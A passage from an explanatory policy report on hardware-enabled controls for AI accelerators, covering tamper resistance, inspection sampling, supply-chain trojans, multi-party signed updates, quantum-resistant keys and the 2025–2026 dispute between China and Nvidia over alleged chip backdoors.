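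Neither Intel nor AMD treated the finding as a fault to repair. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the company's protections still don't cover physical attacks of this kind. AMD gave the same reason for not planning a fix, according to The Hacker News (2025). The researchers suggested software countermeasures, which would probably be expensive. There was no evidence that anyone had used the method in practice. The forum post says that Intel can't repair the underlying memory encryption by updating the processor's internal code. Nvidia also acknowledged the findings, according to CyberInsider.

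The security technologist Bruce Schneier rejects the vendors' position in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), arguing that these protections exist precisely to withstand people with physical access. AMD hasn't applied its own rule strictly, either. In December 2025 it released firmware to mitigate another weakness that requires physical access, described in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, even though it considers that weakness out of scope. Calling an attack out of scope is therefore partly a decision about what is worth fixing. A regulator has to account for physical access because the chip's owner always has it.

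For training chips, the finding most weakens signed logs, which rely on keys in both the server's processor and the GPU. It does not show that anyone can extract the key inside a GPU. An H100's memory is in the same package as its processor, so tampering with the connection between them would probably be much harder than tampering with the connection to a server's replaceable memory. A forged report also would not remove a limit or licence check from the chip's circuits.

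According to Tom's Hardware, a flaw that researchers described in 2026 allowed a dishonest cloud company to forge attestation reports from AMD's EPYC server processors without physically tampering with the machine, and the attack succeeded every time. The cost per machine would be close to zero, as with the mining limiter.

### Making each chip harder to alter

The circuits in a modern chip are extremely small and lie beneath many layers of metal. O'Gara and colleagues note that features are still shrinking and the number of metal layers is rising, which makes it harder to find and alter a particular security circuit. But the microscopes and ion-beam machines used for this work are becoming cheaper, and chip makers need similar equipment to diagnose faults. It is unclear whether the cost of removing a control is rising or falling overall.

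The thousands of security blocks in Petrie's embedded off-switch would raise c because an attacker would have to work on each one. Suppose a chip has 10,000 blocks and each takes one minute of machine time. One chip would take almost a week. At $200 an hour, that is about $33,000, more than the chip costs. At the same rate, 10,000 chips would take 190 machine-years. A flaw shared by all the blocks could reduce this work.

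Ansari doubts that the blocks can be both small and secure. Petrie allows 40,000 transistors per block, which Ansari considers tight once designers add protection against power measurements and deliberately induced errors. The blocks would also be spread across the chip, with no single protective boundary around them. Ansari bases this doubt on experience with smartcards and payment terminals, not on tests of a finished block.

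Designers can also make an attacker pay F more than once. O'Gara and colleagues suggest giving chips different security designs, so that a method for defeating one wouldn't work on the others. If the 10,000 chips were divided equally among five designs, and each design cost $10 million to defeat, the owner's research would cost $5,000 a chip instead of $1,000. The designs could differ in small reconfigurable areas, like the patches of FPGA that some ASICs already contain, although someone would then have to protect the bitstreams that configure them. Using several designs conflicts with the earlier idea of cutting costs by putting one standard security block in every accelerator.

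### Enclosures that react

Another option is to seal the chip in an enclosure that detects intrusion. The walls can contain a conductive mesh whose electrical properties change when it is cut. Some designs send radio waves through the enclosure and measure how they reflect, and other sensors can detect abnormal light, voltage or temperature. When a tamper-responsive enclosure detects an intrusion, it erases secrets or permanently disables the chip. Petrie and Aarne list several ways to disable it, including a destructive voltage surge and a reactive material that burns out the circuits. The sensors need a battery to keep working when the server is unplugged.

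The main benchmark is FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for devices that hold cryptographic keys. At level 4, the highest, a device must detect penetration from any direction and immediately erase its unprotected secrets. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices on sale with the top FIPS 140 rating, all made by IBM or Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device.

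A level 4 rating would not be enough for a control on training, because an AI chip might still compute after losing its keys. One remedy is to encrypt firmware that the chip needs with a key derived from tiny irregularities in the enclosure, so that cutting the enclosure destroys the key. But if every chip uses the same firmware, an attacker needs only one leaked copy to restart all of them, and c falls to little more than the cost of opening each enclosure.

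Cooling makes enclosures much harder to build for accelerators than for key-storage devices. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. If the protective layer goes between the chip and its cooler, it has to be very thin and conduct heat well. If it surrounds both, the wall has to let heat out without giving an attacker a way in. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path, or using a sealed liquid loop that transfers heat at the wall.

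Fast links between GPUs cause a similar problem because they have to pass through the enclosure. The data must be encrypted while it is outside the enclosure, or an attacker could read or change it without opening anything. Checking the data for changes takes computing power, so Petrie and Aarne suggest checking only a random sample, which an attacker can't predict.

A larger enclosure around a rack of 72 GPUs would keep most of these links inside, and engineers could probably design it faster. But one successful intrusion would expose all 72 chips. If defeating an enclosure costs $100,000, c is $100,000 with one GPU inside and about $1,400 with 72.

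Larger enclosures also make repairs difficult. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Hardware problems caused most of the unexpected interruptions. If each GPU had a 5% chance of failing in a year, a sealed rack of 72 would have a 98% chance of at least one failure. The manufacturer could include spare chips. That would be easier in Nvidia's racks, where switches connect the GPUs, than in Google's TPU grids, where a failed chip disrupts the routes between its neighbours.

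False alarms would also be costly. If each enclosure held one chip and had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of destroying it by mistake, a 10,000-chip cluster would lose ten chips a year. Replacing all ten would cost $250,000, and each loss could interrupt a training run.

### On the main die or beside it

A control on the accelerator's main die is harder to separate from the chip than one in a network card or another added part. Someone can remove an added part with ordinary electronics tools, or divert accelerators from the supply chain before the part is installed. Neither is possible when the control and the accelerator are made with the same masks.

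Work on circuit boards can also become routine. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted gaming graphics cards for use in AI data centres. The conversions showed that people can rebuild cards in large numbers when the chips are valuable enough, though they didn't involve removing a security device. One countermeasure is pairing, in which the accelerator checks an added part's identity and won't run without it, so part of the control is back on the main die.

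*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues for separate verification hardware. Improving the security of an AI chip may require delaying or replacing the whole chip, which conflicts with the manufacturer's commercial interests. A separate device can be simpler, dedicated to security, and much cheaper to replace. If a flaw affected the control on 4 million H100s and H200s, new $1,000 monitoring devices would cost $4 billion, compared with about $100 billion for new GPUs. However, the devices would need stronger physical protection or more frequent inspections.

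### When evidence of tampering is enough

A tamper-evident enclosure shows that someone has opened it but doesn't disable the chip. It is simpler to build because it needs no self-destruct mechanism and probably no battery. Seals and cameras can add evidence, as they do for nuclear material. Petrie and Aarne think tamper evidence may be enough where inspectors can access the chips and don't have to stop misuse immediately.

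Inspectors don't need to examine every chip. If a share q of the chips is altered and they examine n at random, then:

**chance of finding at least one altered chip = 1 − (1 − q)^n**

With 1% of the chips altered, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one:

| Share of chips altered | Chance of finding one in a sample of 300 | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Over 99.9% | 29 |
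| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |

The total number of chips hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. A sample of 300 works almost as well for a million chips as for 10,000. The quality of each inspection matters more. If inspectors recognise only half of the altered chips they examine, a sample of 300 has a 78% chance of exposing the tampering, and they would need to inspect 598 chips to raise that to 95%.

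Checking seals should be quick and cheap, but an edit inside the chip may leave no trace on the outside. Inspectors might have to cut chips open to find one, and 300 H100s would cost $7.5 million, or 3% of the value of a 10,000-chip cluster. Inspectors also have to choose which chips to examine themselves. Petrie and Aarne warn that an owner could report a few altered chips as lost, so inspectors should treat missing chips as suspicious.

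Inspecting a sample of chips works best against an owner who has to alter many of them, such as one trying to escape a limit on training. It works badly against key theft because altering one machine in 10,000 may be enough to steal a key. Large-scale tampering also takes more people, any of whom might report it, but Petrie and Aarne cite Volkswagen's emissions fraud to show that dozens of employees can take part in such a deception.

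### Who could defeat which layer

Early proposals set a very high standard for physical security. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo on the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's website, required that even sophisticated tampering be unable to bypass the check without permanently disabling the device. The stated hope was to have convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. Petrie and Aarne later settled for making circumvention cost more than it is worth to most actors. In April 2026, Ansari classed guarantee processors as still needing research and development.

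Ansari argues that the necessary standard depends on the adversary, and distinguishes three tiers:

- **Commercial actors** want to avoid licence costs or reporting duties. They would mostly look for weaknesses in firmware and rules, which secure boot and signed firmware can largely address.
- **Well-resourced non-state actors** in permissive countries could also carry out selective physical attacks with equipment that is commercially available.
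- **States** have specialised laboratories and could edit circuits inside a chip. Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a state to do this to thousands of chips, and is more worried about backdoors inserted during design or manufacture.

Adversaries differ in their exposure to inspection as well as in their resources. Tamper evidence may deter a company in a country with regular inspections, because the company wants to avoid getting caught. It won't deter a smuggler whose chips no inspector will ever see, even if the smuggler has a much smaller budget, so a control against that smuggler has to stop the chip from working.

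The table applies Ansari's tiers to the main layers. Only the ratings for drivers and server processors are based directly on demonstrated failures, and the others are judgements.

| Where the control is | Withstands a commercial actor? | Withstands a non-state group? | Withstands a state? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver or other software | No | No | No | Mining limiter |
| Signed firmware with secure boot | Probably | Doubtful | Unlikely | Judgement, informed by flaws in other chips |
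| Trusted execution environment in a server processor | Only if inspections deter tampering | No | No | 2025 attestation findings |
| Circuits on the main die | Probably | Probably, for large numbers of chips | Possibly, for large numbers of chips | Judgement |
| Tamper-responsive enclosure | Probably | Probably | Unlikely | Judgement, since nobody has tested one on a frontier accelerator |

Petrie and Aarne are less confident than Ansari that physical attacks won't scale. They think a state that openly broke a treaty could assign thousands of experts to disabling controls systematically. They also think states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, but that the cost per additional device is hard to estimate. The 2023 assembly lines support their concern about controls in added parts and circuit boards. Ansari's view seems more plausible for circuits inside the main die, but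 no published test gives a value of c for an AI accelerator.

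## Who can inspect, update and accept a fixed control

Making a control harder to remove also creates problems for owners who don't plan to remove it. Buyers can't easily tell what a fixed circuit does, so they have to trust the people who designed and made the chip. The rules and cryptography in a control go out of date during a chip's life. If another country's government can change the control, some buyers may not want the chip.

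### Checking what a chip contains

A dishonest designer or factory could add a hidden circuit, called a hardware trojan, that leaks keys, omits some work from a usage count or switches the chip off. The buyer has to trust many companies not to do this. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* says up to ten parties may have access to a chip before it reaches the buyer, during steps such as packaging and testing.

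Publishing a control's design lets anyone check it for mistakes or backdoors, as they can with OpenTitan and Caliptra, the two open-source roots of trust. Nvidia is unlikely to publish the design of a whole GPU, but Petrie and Aarne argue that a guarantee processor could be open without revealing trade secrets, because it is small, simple and less important to the accelerator's speed. They estimate that designing one would take 10–40 person-years, perhaps starting from OpenTitan.

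The design of physical protection is harder to publish. IBM and Private Machines reveal little about how their top-rated enclosures resist tampering, because attackers generally have the advantage in hardware security and secrecy makes attacks harder. A buyer could therefore inspect the full design of an open guarantee processor but would still have to trust that the enclosure around it resists tampering.

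A published design also doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing the design with physical scans of randomly selected chips. *Name that Ware, January 2023*, a post on the hardware blog Bunnie Studios, includes photographs, apparently taken through the back of a die, with a resolution of about 3 micrometres per pixel. On an H100, one pixel of that size would cover almost 900 transistors. With such simple imaging, an inspector might notice an extra block of memory but would miss a hidden circuit of 100 transistors. Electron microscopes can show much finer detail, but inspectors usually have to strip away the chip's layers to use them, which destroys the chip.

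The number of chips inspectors have to destroy depends on where the trojan came from. If it is in the masks, every chip contains it, so thoroughly examining one could be enough. If someone swapped a few chips during packaging, inspectors would need a random sample, perhaps of several hundred. Destroying 300 separate guarantee processors at an assumed $1,000 each would cost $300,000, far less than destroying 300 H100s.

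Even if a guarantee processor is trustworthy, the accelerator may not be. Nvidia's GPUs reportedly contain 10–40 small processors for internal management, and Petrie and Aarne cite a description of one such system as having full access to everything in the GPU. A buyer who suspected Nvidia of hiding an off-switch in those processors could not check by inspecting an open guarantee processor beside the GPU.

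Petrie and Aarne also suggest buying guarantee processors from several manufacturers and running the same instructions on all of them. A disagreement between two processors shows that there is a problem but not which one is wrong, so a third is needed for a majority vote. If each of the three had an independent 10% chance of containing a trojan, the chance that at least two did would be 2.8%. But the chance that at least one did would be 27%, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a single compromised processor might be enough to sabotage the accelerator.

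### Running the guarantee logic on an FPGA

FPGAs are a poor choice for training large models but could work well as guarantee processors. Petrie and Aarne give three reasons why an FPGA might be easier to trust than a fixed chip:

- **Its configuration can be public.** Auditors can examine the circuit before anyone loads it. If the FPGA supports attestation, they can then check that the chip is using the version they approved.
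- **Its structure is uniform.** The same logic blocks and wiring repeat across much of the chip, so an inspector can compare each area with its neighbours and look for anything that breaks the pattern.
- **Its logic can move.** Many different bitstreams can produce circuits that do the same job with their parts in different places. A factory that wanted to interfere with a particular check wouldn't know where to put the trojan.

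Suppose an important check could go in any of 1,000 places, and a trojan can interfere with only one of them. If each chip's bitstream puts the check in a random place, the trojan will interfere with the check in about one chip in 1,000.

The inefficiency of FPGAs matters less here because the guarantee processor needs only about 1/192 of a Blackwell GPU's computing power. If the FPGA needed 4.4 times as much silicon for the same work, as in the older comparison for recurrent neural networks, its area would equal about 2.3% of the GPU's. Encrypting all the traffic between accelerators would probably still require fixed circuits.

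But an owner who can reconfigure the FPGA can also delete the guarantee logic, so the FPGA has to reject any bitstream without the right signatures. The circuits that check those signatures are fixed, so moving the rest of the logic around doesn't protect them from a trojan. An accidental flaw in them can also be permanent, as the Xilinx flaw showed. An antifuse FPGA doesn't need this check, but nobody could update its guarantee logic. An FPGA can reduce the fixed silicon a buyer has to trust, but can't eliminate it.

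### Updates that several parties must approve

On most devices, the manufacturer alone decides which updates are valid. If a control applied to rival companies or countries, this arrangement would let one company tighten the rules for everyone or remove them. Petrie and Aarne propose that the guarantee processor accept an update only if at least k of n authorised parties have signed it. The processor checks each signature against its list of authorised keys, ignores duplicates, and accepts the update once it has counted k valid signers.

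The number of parties that can block an update is:

**refusals needed to block an update = n − k + 1**

With five parties, the choices look like this:

| Signatures required | Keys a thief must steal | Refusals that block an update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring more signatures protects against stolen keys and prevents a small group from imposing its own rules, but it also means one or two parties can more easily delay an urgent security fix. Petrie and Aarne suggest varying the requirement by the type of change. For example, three of five parties might be enough to move a training limit within an agreed range, while replacing the whole program might require four.

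An update can also change the list of parties. If three of five signatures were enough for that, three parties could remove the other two, so changes to the list should probably require the most signatures. The system also doesn't determine who the five parties should be. *can hardware save us from software*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists related questions, including who issues licences, who enforces the rules and who gets access to monitoring data.

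A party can prove that it signed an update by showing the signature, but it is much harder to prove that it didn't sign a second, secret one. Petrie and Aarne say this would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds the party's private key. A buyer worried that someone might send special firmware to its chips would need that evidence, because a public copy of the official update doesn't rule out a secret one.

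If the guarantee processor only attests to what a chip has done, owners can choose whether to install updates, because each report shows which rules were in force. To enforce new rules, Petrie and Aarne propose that the chip's operating licence specify a minimum version.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives three months as an example of how often a chip might have to install an update, though the interval would be adjustable. In that time, 100,000 chips could finish three training runs of 10^26 operations under the old rules. Shorter licences would make chips adopt new rules sooner but create more work for owners. In isolated data centres, a data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction, could deliver licences without letting any information out.

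Regular licences create a risk of deadlock. If the parties can't agree on a new licence, all the chips that depend on it will stop. Petrie and Aarne therefore discuss a minimal version of the rules that nobody can revoke. Under it, a chip might run more slowly, or only in small clusters, but it would never stop completely. The minimal rules would have to allow enough to protect the owner, but not so much that the control had little effect. They would also bring back the main problem with boot ROMs, because nobody could fix a security flaw in them without the owner's cooperation.

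### Keys that quantum computers could break

Most digital signatures rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a practical amount of time. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve many of them and calculate a private key from the matching public key. Every controlled chip needs the regulator's public key, which usually isn't secret. An attacker with such a computer could therefore sign weaker rules or unlimited licences without opening a chip. The attack would be enormously expensive to develop but would cost almost nothing per chip.

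Requiring several signatures wouldn't help if they all used the same vulnerable signing method. Petrie and Aarne recommend methods designed to resist quantum computers, and note that progress in AI might bring those computers sooner. This is more urgent because chips designed now may still have to check signatures in the mid-2030s.

Caliptra's requirement for two kinds of signature is a sensible precaution. Mathematicians have had less time to find weaknesses in the newer methods, so relying on those alone would also be risky. Withdrawing a key through the fuses doesn't help if the signature method itself fails and the boot ROM contains no other. With an FPGA, the authorised parties could install a new signature method for the guarantee logic, but they couldn't change the one that the fixed circuits use to check the bitstream.

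Quantum-resistant keys are especially hard to fit into Petrie's embedded off-switch because it repeats its security circuits thousands of times. If 10,000 blocks each stored one of Caliptra's larger public keys, the keys would take up about 26 megabytes. The blocks could share one copy, but an attacker who replaced it would defeat every block.

### China's dispute with Nvidia

In July 2025 Nvidia prepared to resume sales of its H20 chip to China, after the US government promised to lift licensing restrictions. On 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company to explain "backdoor security risks" in the chip and submit documents. According to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator pointed out that American lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips. It also claimed that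 American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies as mature. The statement TRT World quotes contains no technical evidence of a backdoor.

Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, claimed that hardware backdoors could let someone turn off the H20 remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors, according to dientuungdung.vn's *Nvidia phản bác cáo buộc bảo mật từ Trung Quốc*.

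Nvidia also opposed adding such features in future. In a company blog post in August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a kill switch would be a permanent flaw that owners could not control and that hackers and hostile governments would try to exploit. He contrasted it with optional software, such as a service for finding or wiping a lost phone. He also cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found security flaws.

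Reber's argument works best against a secret switch that someone can trigger remotely. The control could instead be public, and the chip could stop when its licence expired, without receiving any signal. Petrie and colleagues would also keep the enclosure's tamper response separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger the response remotely. But licensing still creates a central point of failure, because an attacker who shut down the licensing service could eventually stop every chip that depended on it. A government could do the same by refusing to renew licences. Publishing the design would show a Chinese buyer how this worked, which might make the chip less attractive.

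Since then, the Chinese government has continued to limit purchases of Nvidia's chips, while Nvidia has accepted more tracking. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) reports that in January 2026 China restricted H200 imports to "necessary" and "special" cases, such as university research. Chinese customs officials blocked shipments, and some suppliers of H200 parts paused production, according to a Financial Times report cited in Mint's *US Select Committee alleges Nvidia's AI tech is ‘powering Chinese military’*. The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that later in the year Nvidia was still selling only small numbers of H200s to China because Beijing was slow to approve purchases.

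In October 2026 Nvidia called the diversion of controlled American products insignificant, according to Infobae. On 3 December its chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to the Senate Banking Committee that people were smuggling computers with restricted Nvidia chips into China. His prepared testimony presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to detect and prevent diversion, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*. CBS News reports that Nvidia has also promised to check customers' sites after delivery.

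These steps are consistent with Nvidia's opposition to kill switches, because neither an inspection nor a location report stops a chip from working. They may still make Chinese officials more suspicious, since tracking was one of the features their regulator complained about in 2025.

### Do controls drive buyers away?

The Chinese case is weak evidence that controls drive buyers away. BGR lists several possible motives for the January restrictions, including support for domestic chip makers, security concerns and a stronger position in trade talks. The H200 didn't need a licence to operate, and its buyers didn't have to use Fleet Intelligence. If security was part of the reason, China was reacting to what the chips might contain or what the US government might require later.

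Chinese companies seem to have been much keener on Nvidia's H200 chips than their government was. According to BGR, they had ordered about 2 million for 2026, worth more than $54 billion, while Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock. The backdoor accusations had been public for months by then. Continued smuggling also suggests that many buyers prefer an Nvidia chip with a suspected backdoor to a slower chip without one.

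This preference could weaken as the alternatives improve. Chinese chip makers were reportedly aiming to triple the country's production in 2026. An analyst quoted by BGR estimated that about 60% of China's leading AI models depended on Nvidia hardware. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, has argued that such dependence discourages Chinese companies from developing their own chips. If he is right, a control that frightened buyers away could speed up the growth of suppliers outside the regulator's reach.

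Nvidia's new requirement for overseas cloud companies should provide better evidence, because it applies to a known group of customers and doesn't yet apply to every supplier. If many of those customers moved to AMD, that would suggest they object to the tracking itself. A law covering all American exporters would leave mainly Chinese chips, such as the Siyuan 590, as alternatives. Buyers would then switch only if they disliked the control enough to accept much weaker hardware.

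### Heim's objections

In a post on the limits of hardware-enabled mechanisms, Lennart Heim, who researches compute governance, objects that software or firmware may do the same job as new hardware. Fleet Intelligence is a good example, and Petrie's firmware licence would be another.

Petrie and Aarne accept part of this objection. They think software backed by a trusted execution environment may be secure enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat it. They suggest using such software for international agreements until better hardware is ready. But developers can still run jobs outside the software, so it can't enforce a limit.

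Hardware also has some general advantages. *SoK*, a survey of hardware security by Zhao, Shuang and colleagues, mentions that software attacks can't alter hardware mechanisms and that a smaller interface makes secrets easier to protect. These advantages matter if the owner is likely to attack the control, but they may not justify years of chip development for a cloud company that cooperates with its regulator.

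Heim also objects that adopting these mechanisms too early may backfire. The Chinese regulator's statement shows one way this could happen, because the regulator cited American tracking proposals as grounds for suspicion before any had become law. An early control could also fail publicly, as Nvidia's mining limiter did, and make later ones harder to justify. If designers built the wrong measurement into the circuits, they couldn't correct it until another generation of chips.

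The main argument against waiting is that chips with a built-in control would take years to displace older ones, so a government that waited for a clear need might get them too late. Petrie and colleagues try to avoid committing to particular rules in advance by making the rules updatable. At first, a chip's owner could be the only one with authority over the rules, and could use the guarantee processor to protect its models or prove claims to customers. Petrie and colleagues expect demand for better model security to drive much of the early development, as it did for confidential computing.

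This makes early adoption more attractive to owners but doesn't settle who can change the rules later. If the owner must approve every change, it has little to fear, but a regulator can't impose a limit without the owner's consent. If the exporting country can give itself that authority later, a foreign buyer has good reason to be suspicious. Two countries that signed a treaty could each hold a key and require both signatures for any change. This arrangement wouldn't suit export controls, because the United States is unlikely to give China a veto over rules meant to restrict Chinese buyers.

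Governments could fund the technology without requiring anyone to use it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside research programme could develop a working version for $10 million to $100 million, though they say help from accelerator designers would speed up the work considerably. Heim's warning about early adoption applies much less to research on this scale than to a law requiring the technology in every exported chip.
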